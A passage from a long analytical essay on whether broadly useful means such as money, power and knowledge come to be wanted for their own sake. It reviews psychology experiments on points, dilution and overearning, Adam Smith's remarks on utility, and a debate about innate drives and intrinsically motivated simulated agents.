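*Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a commentary published with the article, objected that the distinction between tools and drugs is too loose to explain much about money, since it is unclear how it applies even to sex, food and drugs. It added that the motives of problem gamblers seem to resemble those of drug addicts literally, not just metaphorically. But problem gamblers keep giving up their money, so they are poor examples of people who want to have money for its own sake.

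Lea and Webley replied that money is best seen as both a drug and a tool. That may well be true, but it makes their account hard to test, because almost any use of money fits Tool Theory and Drug Theory can explain the rest. Their original article also took the power of money as given and asked how to explain it. An experiment would have to measure how much of that power remains when there is nothing left to buy with the money.

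### Points and chocolates

Experimenters can invent a currency and decide exactly what it buys, which they can't do with someone's savings. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Christopher Hsee and three colleagues offered people a choice between a short task that earned 60 points and a slightly longer one that earned 100. The points could buy only ice cream, with vanilla for 60 and pistachio for 100. Most people chose the longer task, although most also said they liked vanilla better. When the researchers offered the ice cream without points, most people chose the short task.

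Those who preferred vanilla did more work for a prize they liked less because it came with 40 more points, and they knew what the points would buy before they chose. They come close to passing the persistence test, since they pursued points past the level at which points did them any good. But they may not have wanted the points for their own sake. They could have assumed that a prize requiring more points must be better. To find out, the researchers would have had to offer extra points that bought nothing and make sure that people knew this.

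The experiment also didn't vary breadth. Its points bought one of two flavours, so a currency can distort people's choices even when it has hardly any uses. Breadth might still have influenced the participants before the experiment. More money and higher marks are better in nearly every situation, so people may have learned to prefer higher numbers in general and applied this to the points, much as the agent in the shared-weight model assigns value to a means in a new context. One could test this by paying one group in points that only ever bought ice cream and another in points that bought twenty different things, with the same number of purchases and equally enjoyable prizes. If the points then stopped buying anything, the breadth hypothesis predicts that the second group would keep working for them longer.

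In the overearning experiments of Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, surplus chocolates were useless because people had to leave behind any they didn't eat. People did roughly the same amount of work whether each chocolate took a few key presses or many, so those who needed only a few ended up with far more than they could eat. People were happier when the researchers capped how many they could earn. If they had wanted the extra chocolates for their own sake, they should have minded going without them. These experiments also didn't vary how broadly useful the reward was, and chocolate is a very narrow reward.

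## Does serving many goals strengthen a means or weaken it?

The experiments with tokens and points left it unclear whether extra uses make people want a means for its own sake. One theory in social psychology implies that extra uses make people less likely to want it for its own sake. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) argued that people feel intrinsically motivated to do something when they see it as inseparable from its goal. They call this means-ends fusion, and they think it is more likely when the activity is uniquely connected to that goal.

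### When an activity and its goal fuse

In their review *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley, two of the fusion theory's developers, use walking to show that an activity's content doesn't determine whether people treat it as an end. Someone strolling in a park will probably say they felt like a stroll, while someone crossing the same park on the way to work can say exactly what the walk is for. Other psychologists had linked intrinsic motivation to particular contents, such as curiosity and mastery. On the fusion theory, a gambler chasing money can be intrinsically motivated, and someone who takes a hard training course only to get promoted is not.

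Kruglanski and colleagues identify four things that strengthen the link between an activity and its goal: the two have occurred together many times, the link is unique, the activity resembles the goal, and the goal is achieved soon after the activity.

Uniqueness requires that an activity serve only one goal and that no other activity serve that goal. Breadth interferes only with the first requirement. Money serves thousands of goals, so it falls far short of the first, but many of those goals can't be reached without it. Broad means may also do well on repetition, because people use them so often. The theory therefore implies that breadth makes a means less likely to become an end when everything else is equal, but not that a broad means is always less likely to become one than a narrow means.

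"Intrinsic motivation" in this theory also differs slightly from having an intrinsic goal. Fishbach and Woolley infer it when people say they find an activity interesting or enjoyable, or when they do it because it relaxes them. In this report's terms, a person who knits to relax has relaxation as the end and knitting as a means, however closely the two have fused. Their other measure, in effect a short persistence test, is more useful for our question. Researchers tell participants that the session is over and see whether they carry on anyway.

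### The dilution experiments

The idea that extra goals weaken a means comes from Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski's (2007) dilution model. *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) explains the reasoning. In network models of memory, the more connections an idea has, the weaker each one is. If the links between a means and its goals share a fixed total strength, each new goal weakens the existing links. People judge how well a means serves a goal partly by how strongly they connect the two, so a mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth should seem worse at whitening than one that only whitens.

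In one of the 2007 experiments, participants listed things they could accomplish in a library. Those who also listed two goals they could not accomplish there rated going to the library as more effective than the others did. The library was the same for both groups, so the ratings seem to depend on how exclusive the connection between the library and its goals felt. But people may also have learned from experience that specialised things tend to work better, as a bread knife cuts bread better than a pocket knife does. The ratings also measured how effective participants thought going to the library was, which is different from how much they wanted to go.

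Experiments with food come closer to measuring desire. Fishbach and Woolley report that children aged three to five ate less of a food, such as carrots or crackers, after hearing that it would help them read or count. College students took almost 30% less of a turnip dish when its label called it healthy than when the label described a honey and balsamic glaze. The turnip result is poor evidence for dilution, because only the glaze label makes the dish sound delicious. The children's result also has another possible explanation: they may have learned that adults praise the benefits of food that doesn't taste good. Adults make a similar inference about work. When Woolley and Fishbach promised online workers extra pay for their next task, the workers expected to enjoy it less but actually enjoyed it more.

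The best-known experiment of this kind predates the dilution model. In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett gave children an award with a gold star and a red ribbon for drawing, which they already liked to do. Later, when the children expected no award, they drew much less than before. This is a problem for the breadth hypothesis because the children wanted to draw less after drawing had gained and lost a second use than if it had never had one.

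Higgins and colleagues got a similar result in 1995 without prizes, which might make play feel like work. They gave children a booklet that combined reading with colouring, two activities that children enjoy, then took one of the two away. The children lost interest in the one that was left. Dilution may not be the reason, though, because people who have had two pleasures at once may find one of them dull afterwards, even if the second never weakened the first.

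Results outside the laboratory are mixed. West Point cadets who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate and become officers than those who had only the first motive. But paid firefighters who enjoyed their work and also wanted to help people signed up for more overtime than those who had only one of these motives. Fishbach and Woolley suggest that too many reasons dilute an activity, while too few make it seem not worth doing. This explanation is plausible, but it can fit either result unless they specify in advance how many reasons are too many.

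The dilution effect also did not appear in a study of romantic partners, who often serve many goals at once, such as company, sex and help with the rent. The researchers expected people to become less satisfied with such partners when one goal became especially important, but found no support for this. The study applied the idea to a new setting and did not repeat the original experiments, so its result limits how far the effect extends but does not refute those experiments.

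Schumpe and colleagues extended the model to costs, reasoning that if a new benefit weakens a means' tie to its goal, a new cost should strengthen it. They asked 96 Americans with tattoos how much the tattooing had hurt and how well it had achieved their main aim, such as rebelling against their parents. The two ratings correlated at 0.42, but larger tattoos presumably both hurt more and annoy parents more, so this doesn't establish much by itself. In an experiment, 49 students saw a mouthwash advertised as either burning or not burning. Those who thought it would do more harm also tended to think it more effective. If the effect is real, the damage to his health may make Allport's businessman believe in his work more strongly.

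### Earlier rewards

The fourth item on Kruglanski and colleagues' list, how soon the goal is reached, has better experimental support as a cause of intrinsic motivation than breadth does. In *It's about time* (2018), Woolley and Fishbach asked people to think about a benefit of a late-night news show that would come either while they watched (learning something new) or afterwards (having something to talk about). Those who thought about the immediate benefit were more motivated to watch the show for its own sake.

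They also tested this with money. People read an excerpt from a book, some expecting to be paid immediately and others in a month. The first group enjoyed the excerpt more and was more likely to keep reading when given free time. In another experiment, an immediate bonus increased intrinsic motivation compared with both a delayed bonus and no bonus.

Both groups in the reading experiment earned money, which has the same uses today as in a month, so breadth can't explain the difference. However, being paid may have put people in a good mood, which they mistook for interest in the book. The extra reading makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a good mood can outlast the payment. The experiments also concern the work that brings in money, and don't show that anyone came to want the money itself.

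People's behaviour outside the laboratory is consistent with the idea that timing matters. Fishbach and Woolley asked people in January about their New Year's resolutions and checked on them two months later. Those who enjoyed pursuing a resolution were more likely to have kept it, but how important they thought it was in the long run made no clear difference. But almost everyone who makes a resolution thinks it is important, so the importance ratings may have varied too little to show an effect.

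Timing is hard to rule out as a rival explanation because breadth affects it. Suppose each use of a means comes up at random on one day in ten. A means with one use will first be useful after ten days on average, and a means with ten such uses after about a day and a half. A person could therefore grow fonder of the broader means only because its rewards come sooner. To show that breadth itself matters, an experiment would have to make people wait equally long for both.

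### Can both be right?

As a means serves more goals, its total value could grow even while people connect it less strongly with each one. Dilution concerns the strength of each connection, whereas the breadth hypothesis concerns the total, as in the model with a shared weight.

Some arithmetic shows when this would happen. Suppose each goal contributes its importance times the strength of its connection to the means, and the value of the means is the sum of these contributions. Suppose also that the strengths are equal and always add up to 1. With one goal of importance 12, the means is worth 12. With three such goals, each connection has a strength of 1/3 and contributes 4, so the total is still 12. If we take the fixed total strength literally, adding equally important goals doesn't change the value of the means.

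The value of the means changes if we relax either assumption. If three goals leave each connection with a strength of 1/2 instead of 1/3, the means is worth 18. If we keep the total strength fixed but add a second goal worth only 2 to the first, the value falls from 12 to 7, because half of the connection now goes to something the person hardly cares about. That might be why small children were put off by hearing that carrots would help them count, while firefighters, who cared about both of their reasons, worked more. It doesn't explain the West Point cadets so well, since a better job presumably matters to them.

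The goals a person has in mind also matter. Someone thinking about only one of the three goals gets 4 from the broad means and 12 from a means devoted to that goal. *The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011) reports that people with several goals in mind look for means that serve all of them. *Beyond Goal Commitment* (Bélanger, Schumpe and colleagues, 2016) found that the more people expected to reach their goal, the more effective they considered a means that served several goals at once. Both findings are about choosing a means for what it does, not about wanting it for its own sake.

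For money, the two views are compatible. Dilution predicts that a banknote will feel less closely tied to a holiday than a travel voucher does, and the breadth hypothesis predicts that people will still want money in general. If both were true, we would see roughly what Mill describes, people whose desire for money grows while their desires for what it buys fade. But fusion theory can explain the same people without breadth. Once someone has the goal of being rich, every pound earned is immediate progress towards that goal and closely resembles it. This still leaves unexplained where the goal came from.

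A fly rod is good only for fly-fishing, so the views differ more sharply about it. If fusion theory is right, an angler could easily come to enjoy casting for its own sake, even on a lawn. Under the breadth hypothesis, this should happen less readily than with a broader means the angler has used as often and with as much pleasure. Fusion theory more easily explains Allport's musician, who loved one instrument above everything else.

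Suppose someone runs for health, for company and to lose weight. Dilution predicts that running will seem less healthy to them than to someone who runs only for health. It may also feel less like an end. The breadth hypothesis predicts a stronger attachment. To test this, all three reasons would have to disappear, because a runner whose friends move away still has two good reasons to run.

An experimenter can arrange this with an invented currency. To separate the two views, we need to add to the comparison suggested earlier between points that buy one thing and points that buy many. One group could make 40 purchases of a single kind of prize, and a second could make ten purchases of each of four kinds. The second group would have less practice with each prize, which could weaken the connections by itself, so a third group should make only ten purchases of the single kind. The prizes should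 be things that people don't tire of quickly. Half of each group would get their prizes at once and half after a delay.

Before the points lose their value, the experimenter would ask people how good the points are for getting one particular prize. If dilution occurs, the group with four kinds of prizes should give a lower rating than the group with the same amount of practice on that prize. In the persistence test that follows, people could earn more points or do something else they like equally well. If the group with four kinds keeps earning longer than the group that made 40 purchases of one kind, variety has increased the value of the points beyond what frequency can explain. This could happen even if the same people had rated the points as less effective. If the two groups stop at the same time, but people who got their prizes at once keep earning longer than those who waited, timing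 predicts persistence better than variety does.

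## Which broadly useful things do people not want for their own sake?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, we can check the breadth hypothesis against everyday things, as long as we don't start from money and power. Writers on this subject discuss those two because so many people love them, so they are bound to fit. Relying on them would be like testing whether practice makes musicians famous by interviewing only famous musicians. They will all have practised, but so have thousands of musicians nobody has heard of.

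A fair check also needs broad means that people don't love, and narrow ones.

| | Often wanted for its own sake | Rarely wanted for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad use** | Money, power, knowledge | Air, clean water, electricity, roads, passwords |
| **Narrow use** | Stamps, chess skill | A bus ticket |

These entries come from everyday observation, not a survey, but most pass a rough persistence test, in that people lose interest in them once they are no longer useful. A diver watches her air supply underwater and forgets about it on the boat. When a website closes, its users stop caring about their passwords. Stamp collectors, by contrast, prize used stamps, which can no longer send a letter. Water is a slightly awkward entry because a thirsty person wants a drink directly, though few people want to have water the way a miser wants to have money.

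Using a list that psychologists made for another purpose helps avoid picking convenient examples. For *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) collected 161 motives, mostly from earlier psychological writing, and had 489 people sort them by similarity. The list includes making a lot of money, controlling others and being curious, but not air, water, electricity, roads or passwords. These omissions are only weak evidence that people don't want those things for their own sake, because psychologists may leave out what everyone wants and nobody has to think about. Talevich and colleagues give wanting water when thirsty as an example of a motive, although it isn't among their 161. The list also includes being able to meet one's financial needs, which sounds like a means.

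Because people don't love some broadly useful things for their own sake, breadth can't be enough to turn a means into an end. It could still raise the odds. Suppose people love 5 out of 50 broad means and 50 out of 5,000 narrow ones. Then 90% of broad means are unloved and ten out of every eleven loved things are narrow, yet a broad means is still ten times as likely to be loved. Nobody has counted, but the real figures could look something like this, since for every kind of thing that people collect there are a great many others, such as bolts and bus tickets, that hardly anyone does.

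We can still ask what separates money from electricity, which is nearly as useful.

### Shortage and steady supply

People run short of money but hardly ever run short of air. In rich countries, water and electricity are also available whenever anyone wants them, so people rarely notice them. This constant supply could keep people from learning to value air, water and electricity, because a learner finds out what a means is worth by comparing having it with lacking it. If so, the breadth hypothesis might still hold for means that people sometimes lack.

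Passwords don't fit this explanation. People know what it is like to lack a password, because they forget them and get locked out, but they don't grow fond of passwords. Some civil servants love money even though their salaries can be as dependable as the electricity supply.

A better test is how people treat food and water after a shortage, because the supply changes while the uses stay the same. If going without things made people want them for their own sake, deprivation should predict hoarding. *Understanding hoarding behaviours in the context of homelessness* (Zortea, Symington and colleagues, 2026) reviews mixed evidence for that link. One earlier study found that hoarders were no more likely than other people to have lacked money, food, clothing or decent housing. In another, about 20% of people with hoarding problems had at some time lived in inadequate housing, compared with 5% of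 the general population, but hoarding can itself get people evicted.

Zortea and colleagues then compared 47 people who hoarded and had been homeless in the past ten years, 43 who hoarded but had not been homeless, and 39 who had been homeless but did not hoard. Both groups of hoarders feared future shortages more than the people who had only been homeless. Hoarding was most severe among those who had not been homeless, although they also had more space for possessions. Hoarding therefore seems more closely linked to fear of shortage than to shortage itself. The study can't show whether the fear causes the hoarding or the reverse, and it relied on people's own reports.

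*Impact of Childhood Environmental Unpredictability on Hoarding Behavior* (2025) suggests that an unpredictable supply of things such as food in childhood leaves people feeling insecure, and that hoarding helps them feel safe. This would explain why someone keeps a cellar full of water long after the taps are running again. But that person wants the water in case the taps fail, so it remains a means. They doubt that the payoff has gone, and such doubt can spoil a persistence test.

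Some hoarders do seem to want things for their own sake. Both groups of hoarders in the homelessness study were also more emotionally attached to their possessions than the third group, often because the objects reminded them of other people. Broad usefulness has little to do with this. According to a definition that *Hoarding Disorder and Diogenes Syndrome* attributes to Frost and Hartl, hoarders keep large numbers of possessions that seem useless or of limited value.

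Scarcity also doesn't easily explain why rich people keep earning. Hsee's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), which lists papers with their abstracts, summarises experiments by Li and Hsee on how hard people will work for a reward, such as how far they will walk to claim a voucher. How much money people already had made little difference. When the researchers prompted them to consider whether they needed the reward given what they had, the richer ones became less willing to pursue it. So people who have plenty of money may keep chasing it simply because they haven't thought about whether it is scarce for them.

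### Numbers that go up

Money and stamps come in units that people can store and count. In the ice-cream experiment, adding points led most people to choose the longer task. Spiller and Ariely (2020) describe this as a general tendency to focus on a medium beyond what it will get them. They also note that people respond to changes in the face value of prices and wages even when the real value stays the same.

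A number can motivate people even if they can't use it for anything. In six experiments by Shen and Hsee, people did better at a task when they saw a number that rose faster and faster as they worked. This happened even when the number wasn't tied to any reward. *Hedonomics* (Tu and Hsee, 2018) gives the example of a game score that goes 10, 20, 40, 80, 160. A score that rises by 100 each time motivates players less, although it starts much higher.

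People may pursue high numbers because they like getting a response to what they do, rather than because they want the numbers for their own sake. In eight other experiments that Hsee summarises, people were more likely to repeat an action, such as putting money in a donation box, if a sound or an image followed it, even when the sound was annoying. A rising score might have the same effect on a player.

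The overearning experiments also suggest that the number of chocolates matters less to people than one might think. Chicago Booth Review reports that people who needed 120 presses for each chocolate pressed about 300 times on average, while those who needed only 20 pressed about 214 times. If the second group had wanted a large pile of chocolates for its own sake, they would presumably have pressed more than the first, because each press earned them more.

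Among the examples in the table, being countable and storable is neither necessary nor enough to make people want something for its own sake. People want power for its own sake even though it is hard to count. Passwords and bus tickets are easy to count and store, but people want them only as means. An electricity meter measures precisely how much customers have used, and they want that number to be low. A bank balance, by contrast, shows how much they have. So if numbers do encourage attachment, they are probably running totals of what a person owns.

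### Hard work and pleasure

People might love what they have worked for. That would explain why they love chess skill, which takes years to acquire, but not air, which takes no effort. But Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) had people choose between money and an item that came with different amounts of stair-climbing, and report that effort lowers the value of an outcome in some situations and raises it in others.

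Everyday cases are just as mixed. In places without taps, people walk for hours to fetch water, and most would gladly never do it again. A long password is harder to remember than a short one and more annoying. People who inherit a fortune can become as attached to it as people who earned one.

Pleasure in the getting works better for knowledge. In an experiment that Tu and Hsee describe, people waiting for another study could click ten pens, five of which gave a painful but harmless electric shock. When labels showed which pens were which, they clicked fewer of them than when they didn't know. Both groups had the same wait, so boredom alone can't explain the difference. The participants seem to have wanted to find out, although the answer was useless to them and finding out could hurt. This is good evidence that people want some knowledge for its own sake, and none at all that they do so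 because knowledge is broadly useful. (The desire to find out may be inborn.)

Pleasure doesn't work as a general rule, though, because water and money don't fit it. Drinking when thirsty is one of the strongest everyday pleasures, but it doesn't lead people to accumulate water. Plenty of people dislike their jobs but love the money they earn.

### Being ahead of other people

Neighbours breathe much the same air and get their water from the same mains, so nobody gets ahead by having more of either. But they differ in money, power and knowledge, and often everyone can see who has more.

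In 2009, Hsee and three colleagues studied which goods please people only by comparison. According to Tu and Hsee, the team phoned residents of 31 Chinese cities in winter and asked how warm their rooms were, what their jewellery was worth, and how happy they were with each. People mostly compare themselves with others in their own city. So if happiness depends on how much people have, cities where people have more should be happier on average, but if it depends on having more than the neighbours, average happiness should be about the same in every city.

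Within cities, people with warmer rooms were happier with the temperature, and people with more valuable jewellery were happier with their jewellery. Between cities, only warmth made a difference. Chicago Booth Review's *Looking for a Deal on Happiness?* gives the averages for four of them:

| City | Average per home or person | Average happiness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing | Room at 15 °C | 4.6 |
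| Beijing | Room at 18.6 °C | 5.18 |
| Wuhan | Jewellery worth 4,300 yuan | 4.65 |
| Shanghai | Jewellery worth 9,700 yuan | 4.74 |

People in Shanghai owned jewellery worth more than twice as much as that of people in Wuhan, but they were hardly any happier with it. If this were only because people had got used to what they owned, the differences in happiness within each city should have disappeared too, but they remained.

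The survey asked how happy people were, which is different from what they want for its own sake. It also doesn't test broad usefulness directly, since jewellery has few uses. Some evidence suggests that comparison matters for money too. Li, Hsee and Wang ran experiments that varied the real pay of online workers, and found that people got used to a change more slowly when it altered their position relative to others than when everyone's pay changed together.

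Solnick and Hemenway surveyed people about where they care most about having more than others. In the results quoted in a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, intelligence and good looks were near the top, health and safety were low, and holidays were at the bottom. This fits the table fairly well if knowledge is treated like intelligence, and clean air and water like health. But people also cared more about being ahead in public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than in private ones. If that applied to roads, residents would take pride in having better ones than the next town, and perhaps only a few do.

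Rivalry, where one person's gain is another's loss, is a worse predictor than visible differences of whether people will want a useful thing for its own sake. Drivers compete for a parking space but stop caring about it once they leave. People love knowledge even though they can share it without losing it.

Comparison has its own problem as an explanation of intrinsic goals, because a person who wants money to be richer than their brother-in-law wants it as a means to being ahead. That person might be satisfied with much less if everyone else's fortune vanished. Comparison less easily explains the miser who hides his gold and tells nobody, although he could still be comparing himself with others in private.

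### Watches, tweezer-cases and palaces

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), agreed that wealth appeals to people largely because of how it looks to others. He wrote that someone alone on a desert island might not know whether a palace or a case of small gadgets would make them happier. But he thought onlookers admire a palace because it gives its owner "more means of happiness" and those means are cleverly fitted to their purpose, even though the onlookers don't believe the owner is happier than other people.

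Smith thought he was the first to notice that people often value a thing's fitness for its purpose more than the purpose itself. In his example, a man comes home and finds the chairs in the middle of the room. He puts them all back against the wall to clear the floor, then probably sits down on one of them. Moving the chairs was more trouble for him than the clutter would have been.

A lover of watches despises one that loses more than two minutes a day. He sells it for a couple of guineas and buys one for fifty that loses less than a minute in two weeks. The new watch is at least 28 times as accurate, but he is no more punctual than anyone else and no more anxious to know the time. Other people fill their pockets with gadgets that aren't worth carrying, and have extra pockets made to hold more.

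Smith contrasted this with the view of another philosopher, presumably David Hume, that useful things please their owners by reminding them of the pleasures they bring. That view is close to Hartley's, and it predicts that people will like a thing about as much as they like what it does. The watch is a counterexample, if Smith described its owner correctly. He offered no evidence beyond familiar cases, and a man who pays fifty guineas for a watch may want to show it off. Still, the motives that Talevich and colleagues collected include appreciating fine design, keeping things in order, and understanding how physical objects work, which suggests that there are people like the one Smith described.

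People's love of their tools is a problem for the breadth hypothesis, because a beautifully made thing usually does one job. It is easier to see how well a watch fits its purpose than how well a banknote does. Smith thought people admire wealth in the same way, but he meant palaces, gardens and carriages, which visibly provide comfort, while a bank balance has no working parts to admire. However, the onlooker's thought that rich people have *more* means of happiness resembles breadth, and it may be the best argument for breadth in Smith's account.

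The table's entry for roads needs qualifying, because some people do care about roads for their own sake. Smith remarked that a public-spirited man who campaigns to repair the highways does it because he enjoys the thought of a great system running smoothly, and seldom out of sympathy with carters. No doubt some engineers feel the same about power stations. Such people tend to be those who design or improve the system, while those who only use it take no notice. Both groups know how useful roads are, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps how much attention they pay to how the system works.

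Smith also differs from Hartley and Simmel on age, since they thought that the love of money grows in old people. In Smith's example, a poor man's ambitious son works all his life to become rich, and sees when he is old and ill that wealth and greatness are "mere trinkets of frivolous utility". This would mean that his love of wealth depended on never examining it closely, just as people in the joke experiment earned too many jokes until someone asked them how many they wanted. Some old people do love money more and others do lose interest in it, and it would be useful to know which is more common.

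### How much is left for breadth?

Of the features considered here, visible differences between people best separate the things people want for their own sake from the things they don't. People can compare themselves with others in money, power, knowledge, stamps and chess, but rarely do so in air, water, electricity, roads, passwords or bus tickets. This feature classifies all eleven examples correctly, while breadth of use classifies only four correctly (money, power, knowledge and the bus ticket). We shouldn't take this score too seriously, because we chose five of the examples for being broadly useful but not wanted for their own sake, and it is easy to find a feature that fits eleven cases when the answers are already known.

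We learn more by comparing similar things. Gift cards are countable, storable and limited in supply, like cash, but each works in only one shop. Few people hoard them for their own sake, which suggests that broad usefulness helps make people want cash for its own sake. But airline miles also have narrow uses, and some travellers take unnecessary flights to collect them. Airlines rank customers by how much they fly, while nobody ranks people by their gift cards, so comparison with others could explain both cases. The ranks also bring benefits that travellers may want, though.

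Broad usefulness is hard to separate from usefulness for ranking people, because the first may lead to the second. Nearly everyone wants money because it buys nearly everything, so it is a convenient scale for ranking a surgeon against a footballer. If people love money partly because its broad usefulness makes it a common measure of success, then comparing only things that are equally good for ranking people would hide some of the effect of broad usefulness.

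Broad usefulness may also make people less attached to a thing. Everyone needs water, electricity and roads, so governments and companies work hard to make them cheap and reliable, and then people stop noticing them. They can't do the same for money, which loses its value if there is too much of it, or for power over others, which not everyone can have at once. This could be why people want so few of the broadest means for their own sake, and why those few are things that can't be made plentiful for everyone.

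Judging by these cases, I think breadth only weakly predicts whether people want a means for its own sake. If all we know about a means is that it has many uses, we should expect that most people don't want it for its own sake, though they may be slightly more likely to than if it had only one use. Researchers could test this by drawing a few hundred things at random from household budgets and time-use diaries. One group of people would rate how many purposes each thing serves, and another would rate how scarce, countable and easy to compare it is. A third group, unaware of these ratings, would say whether they would still want each thing if it were no longer useful to them.

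## Are the desires for status, power and knowledge learned from their usefulness?

Nearly everyone wants respect, some control over their own life, and knowledge of what is going on. All three help with almost any aim, but people may want them for reasons other than having found them useful. Children, for example, start to explore soon after birth, long before they could have discovered what knowledge is good for. These desires may therefore be weaker evidence for the breadth hypothesis than they seem.

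### Inborn, learned or planned

Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who both write about AI and the brain, debated this question online in 2022. Byrnes suggested three possible reasons why most people might share a useful behavior. They may have an inborn drive to do it, as with breathing. They may have learned from experience that it leads to good things, as with checking the weather forecast before going out. Or they may have worked out or heard from others that it does, as when people avoid prison without ever having been there.

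These explanations make different predictions:

| The desire is | When it appears | What happens when its object stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn | Possibly before any experience of the benefits | It continues |
| Learned | After experience of the benefits | It fades with repeated disappointment |
| Planned | As soon as the person understands the benefits | It stops once the person knows |

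If people want status because they plan to use it to get other things, the desire is instrumental. If the desire is inborn, status is an intrinsic goal, but people didn't come to value it by experiencing its many uses. As a claim about what happens within one lifetime, the breadth hypothesis would be supported only if the desire is learned.

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued that people act as if they were maximising their empowerment, which is roughly how much they can influence their own future. Cannell derived most other desires from this drive, including those for power, knowledge, status and fun. The main exceptions were sex and the love of family and allies. Much of what a person can do depends on other people, so anyone who wants options has a reason to want influence over others. Cannell also pointed to artificial agents whose only goal was some version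 of empowerment. In simple simulated worlds, these agents learned to use keys and escape from predators.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes agreed that status, curiosity and fun tend to give people more options. He thought that people are born wanting status itself, because it gave their ancestors more options and so more descendants. He rejected the idea that people are born wanting options in general and then discover that status provides them. If that were true, he argued, people would want fun and status only for the empowerment they bring. Cannell replied that the desire for status is "not truly innate at all". He argued that children learn very early that their parents' beliefs affect what happens to them, so they try to control those beliefs as they do their own limbs.

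Byrnes's main objection is that an infant can't calculate what will be empowering, because that depends on where it will later be. For example, whether it is useful to carry lock picks depends on where you are going that day. In a city, they might get you through a locked door, or into trouble if a police officer searches you, while on a remote mountain they are just extra weight. An adult can make a sensible guess about the day ahead, but a newborn can't. Yet newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, even though flapping is equally useless to both at that age.

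Cannell answered that an agent needs only a rough estimate based on what it already knows. The same general drive would produce flapping in a bat and flailing in a baby because their arms are built differently. Byrnes thought this couldn't be the full explanation, since newborn humans make stepping movements long before their muscles and brains are ready for walking.

Another participant in the discussion made the simpler objection that nobody would press a button that gave them a hundred new ways to have themselves tortured, even though these would all be new options. People seem to want options for getting things they already like. That is closer to POWER, which averages over possible goals, than to empowerment, which ignores goals.

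### Five kinds of evidence

Byrnes proposed five kinds of evidence for deciding whether a desire is inborn. One is the behaviour of very young or simple animals, which can't have reasoned their way to a desire. For example, baby mice run away from a bird that comes at them even if they have never seen one before. Cannell agreed that this reaction is inborn, but classed it as a starting value, meaning an expectation the mouse is born with, rather than as part of its reward. The persistence test could distinguish the two, because in the shared-weight model a starting value fades if experience keeps contradicting it, whereas an inborn reward stays.

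Another kind of evidence is a benefit that arrives too late to learn from. Many young animals play-fight, which presumably makes them better at fighting as adults, but that benefit may be years away. Cannell replied that play also affects an animal's options immediately. He described a chasing game between his young dog and cat, in which the cat runs because it can't do much once it's pinned to the floor. Byrnes granted that this explains why a cat that is already playing tries not to get caught, but it doesn't explain why the animals start a game when they could ignore each other.

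Byrnes's main evidence that the desire for status is inborn was its heritability. Some people care about status much more than others, and he was fairly sure that this depends partly on their genes and hardly at all on the family they grew up in or their intelligence. He argued that this pattern would make little sense if people wanted status only because it is useful. Cannell answered that genes could influence a learned desire by setting general parameters, such as how much a child values information relative to control. Genes could also have an indirect effect. A tall or good-looking child may find that seeking status succeeds, and so learn to want it more. Heritability is therefore weak evidence that a desire is inborn, even if Byrnes is right about the facts.

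Byrnes also proposed looking at cases where a usually useful response has no use. For instance, people feel envy or anger towards fictional characters, though they have nothing to gain by it. This is close to the persistence test, and it suggests that people don't feel envy only as part of a plan to get something else. But as Byrnes acknowledged, people could have learned a simple rule that usually works without learning its exceptions. An agent with a high shared weight would make the same mistake, so these cases can't distinguish an inborn desire from one learned in many contexts.

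The remaining kind of evidence is physical, either an involuntary expression that accompanies the desire or a part of the brain that controls it. Laughter accompanies play, and rats still play after researchers remove their cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of the learning. Cannell objected that "fun" can describe almost anything people enjoy, and that rats rely on the cortex much less than people do. For status, Byrnes knew of no brain region whose stimulation makes people feel important.

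So Byrnes has a fairly good case about play and a weaker one about status, which was the more important part of the dispute.

### When breadth works on a species

Byrnes and Cannell agree that inborn desires exist because they were useful to our ancestors. This suggests an evolutionary version of the breadth hypothesis, in which means that are useful in many environments would become ends for the whole species. If curiosity helps an animal in forests and deserts, in good years and bad, then animals born curious will do well wherever they live, and curiosity will spread. A fondness for one water hole helps only the animals that live near it, so it is better for each animal to learn where the water is.

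In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested a version of this idea on simulated agents. They searched for the built-in reward that would make a learning agent fittest on average across a set of environments. They expected the best reward to reflect what the environments had in common, and the value function each agent learned during its life to reflect the details of its own environment.

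In one experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. To eat, it has to open a closed box and then eat on the next step, before the food escapes. Its fitness is the number of times it eats. In the harder version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000. The researchers tried about 54,000 rewards, each scoring the agent based on whether it was hungry and which boxes were open.

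The best reward found favoured opening boxes as well as eating, although the obvious choice would be to reward only eating. It gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 after eating and −0.05 at most other times, but only −0.01 when the agent had just opened a box and was still hungry. That small difference was enough to make the agent run back and forth opening empty boxes for the first half of its life. When food arrived, the agent had already learned how to get it. Over its lifetime, it ate more than agents with the best reward for eating alone, which tended to wait beside one box. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take enough time to eat.

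In Rigoli's terms, the fridge now has its own reward. Each agent had to learn the route to the boxes, which differed between environments and had no reward attached.

The other experiment produced a form of curiosity. A simulated bird lives among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can't see it without going there. The bird plans its route, but its model of the world is too simple to take account of which corridors it has just checked. The researchers compared three rewards over lives of 10,000 steps:

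| What the bird's reward favours | Worms eaten on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing things it hasn't done recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms effectively starved almost every time, because it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The best reward weighted novelty (0.989) much more heavily than eating (0.147).

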